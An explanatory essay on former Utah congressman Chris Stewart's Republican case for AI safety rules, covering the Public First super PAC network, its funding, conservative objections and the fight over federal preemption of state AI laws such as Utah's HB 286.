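# Chris Stewart's Republican case for AI safety rules

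## Who is Chris Stewart, and how did he come to campaign for AI rules?

Chris Stewart (born 1960) is a former Republican congressman from Utah who campaigns for legal rules on artificial intelligence. He served in the House of Representatives from January 2013 until September 2023. In November 2025 he and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First, which raises money to elect candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. By safeguards, or guardrails, its founders mean legal duties on AI developers, such as testing models before release, disclosing risks and protecting children. Stewart runs the arm that supports Republicans.

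The testing and disclosure duties mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Few companies can build one, so the duties would fall on a small number of large developers and not on most businesses that only use AI.

Much of the quarrel is about who gets to write the rules. Some states have passed their own AI laws, and many in the industry would prefer a single national standard. Preemption is the legal term for a federal measure that overrides state laws or stops states from making them. Only Congress can do this, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explained in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"*. So when Donald Trump signed that order against "onerous and excessive" state AI laws on December 11, 2025, he had to rely on other powers of his office.

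### Pilot, novelist, congressman

Stewart grew up on a dairy farm in northern Utah, earned a degree in economics and spent 14 years in the Air Force, flying rescue helicopters and then the B-1B bomber. In June 1995 he was the senior project officer for a flight of two B-1s that set a record by circling the world nonstop in a little over 36 hours. After the Air Force he wrote techno-thrillers and popular history, including a *New York Times* bestseller, and ran a consulting firm that worked on energy and the environment. Voters in Utah's 2nd district elected him to Congress in 2012 and re-elected him five times.

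Little in his record in Congress suggests that he favoured regulation. He worked to repeal Barack Obama's health insurance law. He sponsored a bill to open the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisory board to industry experts, and another to demilitarise federal regulatory agencies because he was worried about their weapons. He compared Trump to Mussolini during the 2016 primaries, but later voted with him about 95 percent of the time and defended him through the first impeachment. He made exceptions on regulation where he saw harm to the young or the vulnerable. He helped create the 988 suicide and crisis line, and in January 2023 he proposed barring children under 16 from social media. He resigned that September because his wife was ill.

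Stewart traces his interest in AI to his work on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. In June 2026 he told Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, that no one understood better than he did how important it was to beat China in an AI arms race, but that the committee's part in approving Project Maven had shown him the risks. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to sift drone video, satellite images and other intelligence and to flag possible targets for human analysts. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work started it in April 2017 out of concern about China's military use of AI.

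So the programme Stewart names as his warning was a response to China, which fits with his having both worries at once. But it does little to explain his present campaign, because he doesn't specify in the interview which risks he saw, whether faulty targeting, surveillance or something else. "Approving" may also be the wrong word. The Pentagon created Maven by internal memo, so the committee's role was presumably to oversee the programme and its budget.

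Stewart told Deseret News that his demands come down to "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". Testing follows naturally from watching the military adopt software that picks out targets, and privacy could follow from his work on surveillance. Protecting children does not follow from the Maven story and has a more obvious source in his social media bill. Most likely, he came to AI with two separate concerns, one from national security and one from family policy, and the Maven story accounts for only the first.

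### The think tank post

Stewart took his first formal role in AI policy two years after he left Congress, at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank closely tied to Trump. Its founders have moved in and out of Trump's administrations. Larry Kudlow directed the National Economic Council in Trump's first term, and Brooke Rollins became Secretary of Agriculture in his second, according to Ballotpedia's *America First Policy Institute*. On October 15, 2025, AFPI named Stewart chair of a new team on AI and emerging technology (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). The policy director was Yusuf Mahmood, a lawyer who had worked on AI for the RAND Corporation. Dean Ball, until recently an AI adviser in the Trump White House, joined as a fellow.

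AFPI introduced Stewart as "a nationally recognized expert on AI and national security". As evidence, it cited his committee seats, his place on a China task force, his Air Force service, his books and hundreds of television appearances, but no work on AI.

His own statement that day was cautious, and an AI company executive would have found little in it to object to. He said the team took inspiration from the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published in July, and that the plan promoted innovation and growth "while safeguarding American values". He also said that "America cannot afford to fall behind". He did not mention Maven, testing or any duty on developers.

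The America First Policy Institute published its fuller programme, *America First AI Agenda* (2025), on November 24. AFPI rejected calls for "onerous regulations", which it compared to the environmental campaigns that it believed had ruined American nuclear power. It also rejected calls to speed up AI "without any guardrails", which it dismissed as blind optimism. Its reasons were practical as well as moral. It argued that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust, and that America will lose its lead without wide adoption.

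How far the agenda went towards binding rules depends on the subject. On children, AFPI was strict. It wanted the law to:

- require age verification for chatbots and app stores;
- require companies to detect dangerous conversations with minors and report them to parents and the government;
- forbid chatbots to discuss sex, self-harm or suicide with minors;
- ban all sexually explicit AI images of minors.

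AFPI hedged on transparency, saying policymakers should "require or incentivize" companies to publish their evaluations of their systems, significant security incidents and the value judgements they build into a model's behaviour. "Incentivize" leaves room for a rule with no force. AFPI asked for even less on security. It proposed voluntary guidance for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with a preference in government purchasing for companies that follow it. It also wanted only voluntary guidance on the reliability of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

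AFPI's agenda partly matches the three aims Stewart later gave Deseret News. It fully covers child protection, but it addresses privacy mainly by warning against mass surveillance. Its proposals on children, transparency and security include no duty to test models before release, although publishing evaluations comes close. The agenda shows that an organisation of Trump loyalists could ask for mandatory AI rules in late 2025 without embarrassment. It is weaker evidence about Stewart himself, because AFPI credited the text to an unnamed "team of experts" and did not mention him when it announced the $10 million, three-year initiative behind it on the same day (America First Policy Institute, 2025).

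### The founding of Public First

Stewart's next venture, Public First, almost certainly began one day later, on November 25, 2025, six weeks after his appointment at AFPI. A news roundup from the Institute for Family Studies puts the group's announcement on a Tuesday, and Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, reports that Stewart's Republican super PAC registered on November 25, also a Tuesday.

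He and Carson said they would raise $50 million for candidates who support safeguards, according to a report in The Hill quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. Stewart's tone had changed in the founding press release. In October he had said that America could not afford to fall behind. Now he said "we can't afford to make the same missteps", referring to a government that "fails to act on other emerging technologies". He did not name the technologies, but given his 2023 bill, social media is the obvious candidate.

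These two statements are compatible, since a person can want to win the AI race and also want safety checks. But they were written for different audiences, which matters when judging what Stewart believes. AFPI was seeking influence with the administration, while at Public First he was free to say that the government was doing too little.

Stewart no longer chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). On December 12, 2025, AFPI's statement applauding Trump's order on state AI laws came from Mahmood (America First Policy Institute, 2025). An undated list of chairs on AFPI's website does not include Stewart, and by September 15, 2026, AFPI was calling Michael Faulkender its chair of AI and emerging technology. It is unclear when Stewart left, or whether he left because of the founding of Public First. He no longer speaks for AFPI on AI, and what it has published since he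 left should not be taken as his opinion.

### How the network fits together

Public First consists of a nonprofit and three political committees, a structure based on American election law. The nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, which means it may campaign politically and does not have to name its donors. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, such as on television advertisements, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Unlike the nonprofit, it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

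At the launch, the founders described two super PACs, one for each party, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. A third, bipartisan one registered on December 12, according to Citation Needed, so early and later accounts give different numbers of super PACs. "Public First" may mean the whole network, the nonprofit or the bipartisan super PAC. The spring 2026 balances below come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

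| Body | Legal form | Supports | Cash on hand, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Safeguards in general; candidates of both parties | More than $50 million, according to Carson |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC, run by Stewart | Republicans | About $1.3 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Super PAC | Democrats | About $1 million |
| Public First PAC | Super PAC | Both parties | Just under $500,000 |

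Nearly all the money sat in the nonprofit, Public First, the only body in the network that does not have to disclose its donors. It can pass money to the super PACs as they need it, and Deseret News describes Defending Our Values as funded by the nonprofit. Money also passes between the committees. Axios found that Public First PAC sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values in the first quarter of 2026. A voter who looks up Stewart's super PAC can see that Public First gave it money, but can see who funded Public First only if the donors choose to disclose their gifts, as the AI company Anthropic did with its $20 million. By June 30 the network had raised more than $80 million, well past its original target, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

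Each party presumably has its own committee because a Republican candidate in a primary would rather have help from a Republican-run group called Defending Our Values than from one that also helps elect Democrats. The ban on coordination applies even when the people involved know each other well. Celeste Maloy, one of the candidates Stewart's group has backed, was chief legal counsel in his congressional office before winning his seat. Stewart told Deseret News that the group had interviewed her about AI legislation, like any other candidate, before endorsing her.

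Stewart and Carson set up Public First to counter Leading the Future, and modelled it on that group. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with money from technology executives and investors, that supports candidates who favour light regulation and a single national standard for AI. By the time Stewart and Carson set up Public First, Leading the Future had promised about $100 million for the 2026 elections and had reportedly chosen to target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored an AI bill.

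The older network also has partner committees, Think Big and American Mission, and an issue-advertising offshoot, Build American AI, which campaigns for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Zac Moffatt, one of the network's leaders, is a Republican consultant who worked for Mitt Romney (Fortune, 2025). Stewart pledged $50 million, half as much as his rival, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

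Both networks warn about China and accept a federal role in AI. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Leading the Future's stated mission, which includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Stewart strongly professes the same fear. He told Deseret News that the whole purpose of his group is to press for guidance "from the federal government". The networks disagree about how much that guidance should demand of developers and what the states may do in the meantime.

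## Why does he call AI safety a conservative cause?

Stewart has argued for safeguards in short interviews, press statements and op-eds, and his reasons vary from one to the next. In June 2026 he cited privacy, children and testing to Deseret News. In a Public First Action release on June 30, quoted by Axios, he named children, American workers and keeping advanced technology away from China. In July he added distrust of AI companies. These are all familiar conservative concerns, but they support quite different rules, and a few don't support any particular rule.

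### Children

Stewart argued for rules to protect children online well before he campaigned for AI rules. He told Fox News in February 2023 that his social media bill grew out of the suicide of a family friend's 16-year-old daughter, whose last act was to leave a message for a prevention hotline. KSL's *Should children under 16 be denied access to social media apps?* reports his justification that government already regulates "when my children can drink, when they can smoke, when they can drive". This argument rests on the old conservative premise that society may keep the young away from harmful things that it allows adults.

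He introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *Social Media Child Protection Act* on February 2, 2023. It would have barred platforms from giving anyone under 16 an account. Platforms would have had to check the age of every account holder, adults included, using a government document such as a driver's licence or "another reasonable method". Although Stewart had otherwise worked to rein in federal regulators, his bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law. State attorneys general could also have sued on behalf of residents, and parents of an injured child could have sued for punitive damages.

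The bill stalled in subcommittee. ProPublica's page tracking it, *Social Media Child Protection Act* (2023), lists its last major action as a referral to a subcommittee on February 10, eight days after Stewart introduced it. If this was one of the failures he complained about at the launch of Public First, his own party was partly responsible, since Republicans controlled the House at the time.

The bill was also hard to reconcile with another conservative premise, that parents should decide how to raise their children. Stewart told KSL that it would not displace parents' decisions, but the text has no exception for parents who consent. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Meta and Google, called for educating parents and children instead, and said laws like Stewart's were unenforceable and violated the First Amendment.

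Szabo also disagreed with Stewart about what caused the rise in teenage anxiety and depression. Stewart dated the rise to 2012, when Facebook bought Instagram, while Szabo blamed the pandemic lockdowns. Lockdowns can't explain a rise that began around 2010, but the timing alone doesn't prove that Instagram caused it either.

The lesson carries over to chatbots that talk to children. Senator Josh Hawley, in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, describes a case that supports Stewart's argument. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, began using ChatGPT for homework and, his parents allege, came to confide in it about far darker things. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* concludes from such cases that AI should be kept from children until it meets standards that prohibit designs that exploit them.

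Stewart wanted an age limit for social media, but in his statements on AI he hasn't said whether he wants one for chatbots. A rule about how chatbots interact with minors also wouldn't show whether a frontier model can break into a power company's network, so he needs a separate argument for testing that.

### Holding large companies to account

On July 17, 2026, as his group began a campaign for Republican candidates, Stewart said that the people running AI companies had "spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail is an attack on innovation". He added, "Republicans know better." Both remarks appeared in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

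Stewart's argument rests on the suspicion of Big Tech that has grown on the right in recent years. The America First Policy Institute expressed this view more fully in its AI agenda, arguing that the American people should come first where their interests diverge from Big Tech's. It also accused AI companies of anti-conservative bias and of exposing children to pornography.

Stewart's remark is a weak argument for rules. It gives Republicans a reason to discount what the companies say, but a self-interested claim can still be true, and some rules would slow innovation. The remark also doesn't fit all of the companies. Anthropic funds Public First, which is on Stewart's side of the argument, and the same issue of Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had personally donated $1 million to the network's bipartisan super PAC.

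He also doesn't say what accountability would consist of, though other Republicans have. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, starts from the duty of care, a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm, that makers of planes and coffee pots owe their customers. It argues that Big Tech alone escapes this duty. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) uses the examples of cars and medicines to argue for a milder standard, under which developers should take reasonable steps to understand serious risks and disclose them.

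The difference matters a lot to free-market conservatives. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who warned that Blackburn's draft bill would bring an unprecedented wave of lawsuits. Stewart's 2023 bill, which let parents sue, was closer to Blackburn's approach. Stewart has not said whether he would let people sue AI developers.

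### Privacy

Privacy is the first of the three things Stewart lists, but he says the least about it. He doesn't explain whether he wants to protect Americans from companies that collect their data, from their own government or from China, and he proposes no rule for it. The right has long objected to the state watching citizens, which would make privacy a conservative concern, but he doesn't explain how that leads to a duty on AI developers.

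Stewart discussed AI regulation in late 2025 on Fox News Radio's *Is Congress Capable of Regulating AI?* The published description lists the pace of regulation in Congress, how to balance American competitiveness against concerns about job losses, privacy and safety, and a possible order letting the Justice Department challenge state AI rules. It doesn't include his answers, so it shows that he was willing to talk about jobs and privacy but not what he thinks about them.

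His one detailed proposal points the other way, because checking every account holder's age means that adults must also prove who they are, or at least how old they are. The 2023 bill required platforms to keep that information confidential and secure, but it would still have created new stores of sensitive data in order to protect children. Stewart would face the same trade-off if he wanted age limits for chatbots.

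### Testing before release

Stewart's argument for testing is better developed. He told Deseret News that models should be tested to learn "what potential threats they have" before the public gets them. He described those threats in an August 2, 2026, op-ed for the Washington Examiner, *America must put AI to work defending our critical infrastructure*. In it, he warned that AI can find weaknesses in computer systems quickly and that hostile states could use it against banks, hospitals, electric utilities and telephone networks. He wrote that the goal is to "find the weaknesses before our enemies do". His argument rests on the premise that government exists first of all to defend the country, which few conservatives would dispute.

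The rule he praises is weak, though, because it is voluntary. In June he told Deseret News that he was encouraged by federal moves to get early access to new models, and in August he called Trump's executive order of June 2 "the right foundation". Under that order, developers may let the government test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the America First Policy Institute. Agencies including the National Security Agency use classified tests to determine which models should qualify.

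The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to require licensing or approval. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, took the order as evidence that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

An earlier version would have gone further, giving federal agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure up to 90 days of early access, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026). The White House withdrew it on May 21, hours before Trump was due to sign, reportedly after objections that it could hinder American leadership in AI.

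In his op-ed, Stewart asks for one addition, which is that trusted operators such as banks and broadband providers also get models early. He says this process should "require secure testing". But giving defenders early access is different from checking whether a model is fit for release. A bank that gets a model a month early can repair its software, but it can't stop the developer from releasing the model, and under a voluntary order the government can't either.

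Others on the right have drawn a stronger conclusion from much the same fears. In May 2026 more than 60 self-described America First leaders, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, asked the White House to require government vetting of the most powerful AI systems before release, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). If hostile states are as dangerous as Stewart believes, that is a better argument for mandatory vetting than for the voluntary scheme he praises. He may be accepting what this White House is willing to give and hoping to build on it, as the word "foundation" suggests.

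### China and American workers

The rule that best fits Stewart's words about China is an export control. If the aim is to keep advanced technology out of Chinese hands, the obvious step is to stop selling it to China. His group's advertisements have backed Republicans who support tighter controls on semiconductors, and there are bills for them to support:

- The AI Overwatch Act would write into law Trump's ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*.
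- The MATCH Act would require allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment to line up with American ones. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, 2026, as Griswold and Hammond, two conservative policy directors, noted in a letter urging Republicans to go further.

In this case, the premise supports the rule. But an export control is a different kind of law from the testing and disclosure duties that Public First was set up to promote. A senator could consistently vote for both bills and against every duty on AI developers.

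Export controls can also seriously hurt American companies. Deseret News (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended the models. Anthropic, the largest publicly known donor to Stewart's network, had therefore already been affected by this kind of rule when he called later that month for keeping advanced technology from adversaries.

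Stewart has made almost no testable claims about workers. He spoke of "protecting American families and workers" when he joined the America First Policy Institute in October 2025 and of "defending American workers" the following June, but did not say either time what workers need protecting from or how to protect them. The institute's agenda, which is not Stewart's, did offer a conservative premise, comparing unreliable AI to illegal immigrant labour that undercuts Americans. But it proposed modest remedies, mainly better statistics on skills and more vocational training, and neither would stop a company from replacing its staff.

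### A nonpartisan cause with a Republican pitch

Stewart has repeatedly said that AI safety is not a partisan issue. At the launch of Public First, he said the issue was whether there would be "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created", as quoted by Slashdot. In June 2026, he said regulating AI was "not particularly partisan".

He offered a way to reconcile these in 2023, when he told Fox News that Republicans and Democrats were suspicious of social media "for very different reasons" but could agree about children. On that view, conservatives and others can hold the same position on AI safety for different reasons. This is coherent, and it suits a network with one super PAC for each party. It also means he isn't claiming, as Bannon's allies might, that AI safety belongs to the right, so "Republicans know better" is best read as a line for a Republican campaign.

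In his interviews, statements and op-eds on AI between June 2025 and August 2026, Stewart doesn't mention human extinction or AI that escapes human control. The dangers he describes always come from people, whether executives or foreign governments. "Potential threats" could cover a model that acts on its own, but he doesn't say so.

American Affairs offers a likely reason for Stewart's silence on existential risk. Warnings about it remind many conservatives of climate activists and demands for a globalist bureaucracy, and after Covid they sound like false alarms. Still, a conservative can raise the subject, as an essay in Compact shows. It attacks technologists who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, and argues that conservatives should be wary of what amounts to a secular religion. Stewart's silence may be tactical, or he may not share the worry.

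### What conservatives say against him

The most common objection to AI safety rules is that they will slow America down while China races ahead. Representative Brian Babin (2026), a Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, wrote in February that "speed matters" and that Congress should remove unnecessary barriers.

Stewart himself made a similar argument in a June 2025 op-ed for Roll Call, *AI can sharpen America's edge in the Pacific*. He wanted commanders to test AI and put it into use without years of procurement. He admitted that this meant more risk than the Pentagon usually tolerates, but thought that falling behind China was the bigger risk. He was writing about the armed forces, which can control who uses a system more tightly than the maker of a public chatbot can. But anyone who thinks that China's speed justifies taking more risk with military systems has to explain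 why it doesn't justify the same for commercial ones.

In the August op-ed, Stewart answers that leadership in AI can't be separated from national security, so a lead that exposes American networks to attack is not worth much. A writer in The Blaze grants that heavy-handed regulation could give China the advantage, but denies that this is a reason to resist all regulation. Thirty days of voluntary testing is unlikely to cause enough delay to decide the race. A licensing system with no deadline might, but Stewart has not asked for one.

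Others object that rules protect big companies from small ones. Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics warned the safety push is designed to sideline American companies that favour more open-source models, which others can download and adapt. Stewart's link to Anthropic makes this charge harder for him to dismiss.

The usual reply is that the rules apply only to the largest companies. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), which defends a Utah transparency bill, says the bill covers only the biggest developers, creates no new agency and gives private citizens no right to sue. Stewart doesn't make this reply himself. It works for testing and disclosure rules but not for rules about children. His social media bill had no exemption for small companies, so a hobbyists' forum with user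 accounts would have had to check ages just as Facebook would.

A harder objection to answer came from Phil Lyman, a former state legislator who was challenging Celeste Maloy, the congresswoman backed by Stewart's super PAC, in a Republican primary. In their June 16, 2026, debate, he said government intervention could destroy the free market in AI, and that warnings about losing to China were a ploy to bring Chinese-style mass surveillance to the United States. "We're not losing the race to China on AI," he said, according to Deseret News. He thought Washington was instead trying to catch up with China in surveillance.

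Maloy replied that the states should keep regulating and experimenting, because "the feds aren't as nimble", and praised Utah for protecting consumers' privacy. Her answer deals with only part of the objection, because a state can watch its citizens too. Stewart himself could reply that testing a model before release means examining software, which requires no information about its future users. That would be a good answer on testing, although the National Security Agency's part in the scheme he praises won't reassure anyone who shares Lyman's suspicions. It would not help him defend age checks, which require companies to collect information about their users.

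## Where does he break with industry-aligned Republicans?

Stewart disagrees with industry-aligned Republicans mainly over preemption. Like the AI industry, these Republicans prefer light rules and want the federal government to override state laws. Since 2025, Republican leaders in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress has passed its own rules, and the network Stewart runs with Carson has campaigned against them.

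### A moratorium, a defence bill and an order

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its tax and spending bill, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pushed a version of it in the Senate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*.

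Federal preemption of state law is common, but the AI moratorium was unusually broad, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. It would have overridden a huge range of state laws without replacing them. By contrast, when Congress deregulated the airlines, it stopped states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else.

Republican leaders tried again to pass the moratorium that November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said lawmakers were discussing adding it to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed the idea, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump backs moratorium on state AI regulation*. Stewart and Carson launched Public First during this fight. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill too, despite heavy pressure from the White House and the industry. Steve Bannon told Axios that David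 Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had "face-planted twice on jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

Trump then signed his executive order of December 11, threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Arroyo (2025) goes through the order section by section in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*. The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with listed laws would lose money from a federal broadband programme. Other agencies were to see whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law for Congress that would override state AI laws except those on child safety.

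MacKenzie, in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, quotes Carson's prediction that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", but the first case went the other way. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the challenge two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days after that, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Colorado gave way so fast, though, that the case is weak evidence of how a state that fought would do.

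### The White House stops a Utah bill

Trump had named only Colorado in the order, so many people expected the administration to go after Democratic states. Its next target was a Republican bill in Stewart's home state. HB 286 came from Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work at Google. It applied to companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fell only on those with $500 million or more in annual revenue. As the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) stood on January 28, each of these large developers would have had to:

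- publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property;
- publish and follow a child protection plan, if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model;
- report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and tell the police or a public safety agency within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk.

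The state could have fined a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

These duties were fairly mild, since each company would have written its own plan and no official could have stopped a release. The bill came close to two of Stewart's three stated goals, protecting children and testing models before release, but had little on the third, privacy. It also covered models that evade their developers' control, a danger he doesn't mention.

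White House officials spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable (*Scoop*, 2026). On February 12 they sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" without giving a legal reason.

A House committee had approved the bill unanimously. Days after the memo, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, or set it aside, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) that the bill died in the state Senate, but Utah News Dispatch, like UPR, reported in *White House blocks Utah AI bill* that it stalled on the House floor.

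The White House probably objected to HB 286 because of the duties it placed on frontier developers. It was not trying to stop every state AI law, since Utah's bills on deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships kept moving. Sacks had already complained that a similar California law added to a patchwork of state rules. But HB 286 also covered child safety, and the White House made no effort to save that part of the bill.

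Some Utah Republicans welcomed the bill's failure. State senator Daniel McCay, who later lost a primary to Fiefia, told AP that it went well beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" (*Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2026).

### Preemption in Congress now

In March 2026 the White House published a four-page outline for a national law, which Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise immediately supported, according to ArcaMax. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

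Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as Utah's HB 286. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which were the core of HB 286. That version would still allow state rules that protect minors. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan released a revision that would let stronger state laws stand.

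None of this had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

### The case for one rulebook

Industry-aligned Republicans' first concern is the burden on companies of complying with fifty states' laws. Trump said that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", investment would be impossible. He tied this to the race with China, in which "there's only going to be one winner", according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, argued that developers need certainty, which only Congress can provide, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

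At a panel on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave the example of some state laws that require companies to check users' ages while also restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He warned that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and that some services may leave the stricter states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

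Adam Thierer makes a better argument in his *Testimony* for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads". A national company can't easily build a separate model for each state, so it will follow the rules of the strictest large one. California or New York then ends up setting the rules for Texas, even though conservatives like to call the states laboratories of democracy. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, adds that the Constitution calls for a single national market, so preemption doesn't violate states' rights properly understood.

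Thierer's point is a stronger objection to HB 286 than the patchwork argument is. Because Fiefia's bill resembled California's law, a company could have complied with both using much the same paperwork, but the similarity would also have strengthened California's approach. HB 286 would have exempted small businesses, and it isn't obvious how publishing a safety plan would make a large developer lose the race with China.

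Fiefia's bill even partly accommodated a national standard by letting the state set up alternative ways to comply if the federal government adopted reporting rules at least as strict.

Some on this side ask only for a pause on state laws. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) urged Congress to override certain state laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting framework. But the states would lose their powers immediately, and Congress would have no deadline for the framework. After two years of failed bills, opponents have good reason to want the federal rules first.

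### Stewart's position, and Carson's

Stewart himself has said very little about preemption. In June 2026 he told Deseret News he was "disappointed" by the White House's move against state rules. The newspaper quotes only that word, right after describing the defeat of Utah's HB 286, so he probably meant that bill. In the same interview he said his group exists to seek guidance from the federal government.

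In these remarks, Stewart never objects to a good federal law overriding state law. His 2023 social media bill would have set one age limit for the whole country, which suggests that he doesn't believe in states' rights on principle.

Carson told CNBC, for *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), that given a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". The group's advertising is consistent with this view. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* reports that in February 2026 it praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill to write Trump's call for a national framework into law. In July it planned to praise members of Congress who had worked to keep preemption out of the defence bill. The two advertisements would be hard to reconcile with a strict defence of states' rights, but they make sense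 if the group opposes preemption only until there is a federal law worth having.

So the network's position is conditional. Carson would accept overriding state laws in exchange for strong federal rules, and Stewart probably would too, though only Carson has said so explicitly. That puts them closer to Scalise than the campaign rhetoric suggests. Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do". It is unclear how strong the federal rules would have to be, and Stewart hasn't said whether the FRONTIER Act as first introduced would have been enough.

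The two men also differ in tone. Stewart was disappointed over HB 286, while Carson said that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way", in *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill* from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group he also heads. Stewart may have been gentler because he has to win over Republicans who like Trump.

His former think tank, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), holds much the same view but still sides with the president. Its *An America First Federal AI Framework* supports the December order but says the administration should go after only "the most egregious state excesses". AFPI cites Colorado's law, which it accuses of forcing diversity ideology into AI systems. It wants to keep transparency and child safety laws like those of Utah and Arkansas or, preferably, strengthen them through a federal standard.

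### Conservatives who care more about the states

Wesley Hodges and Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, emphasize federalism more than Stewart does. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (2025), they wrote that the moratorium violated federalist principles and alienated pro-family conservatives. They want Congress to let the states and the federal government offer voluntary charters to AI companies. A chartered company would get some protection from lawsuits in return for meeting the issuer's standards on matters such as transparency and child safety.

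If xAI took a Texas charter, California could not impose conflicting or stricter rules on anything the charter covered. This is a clever answer to Thierer, because no single state could set the rules for the others. But it would let a company avoid the strictest states' rules by choosing a charter from a lenient one, so Hodges and Cochrane add minimum federal protections.

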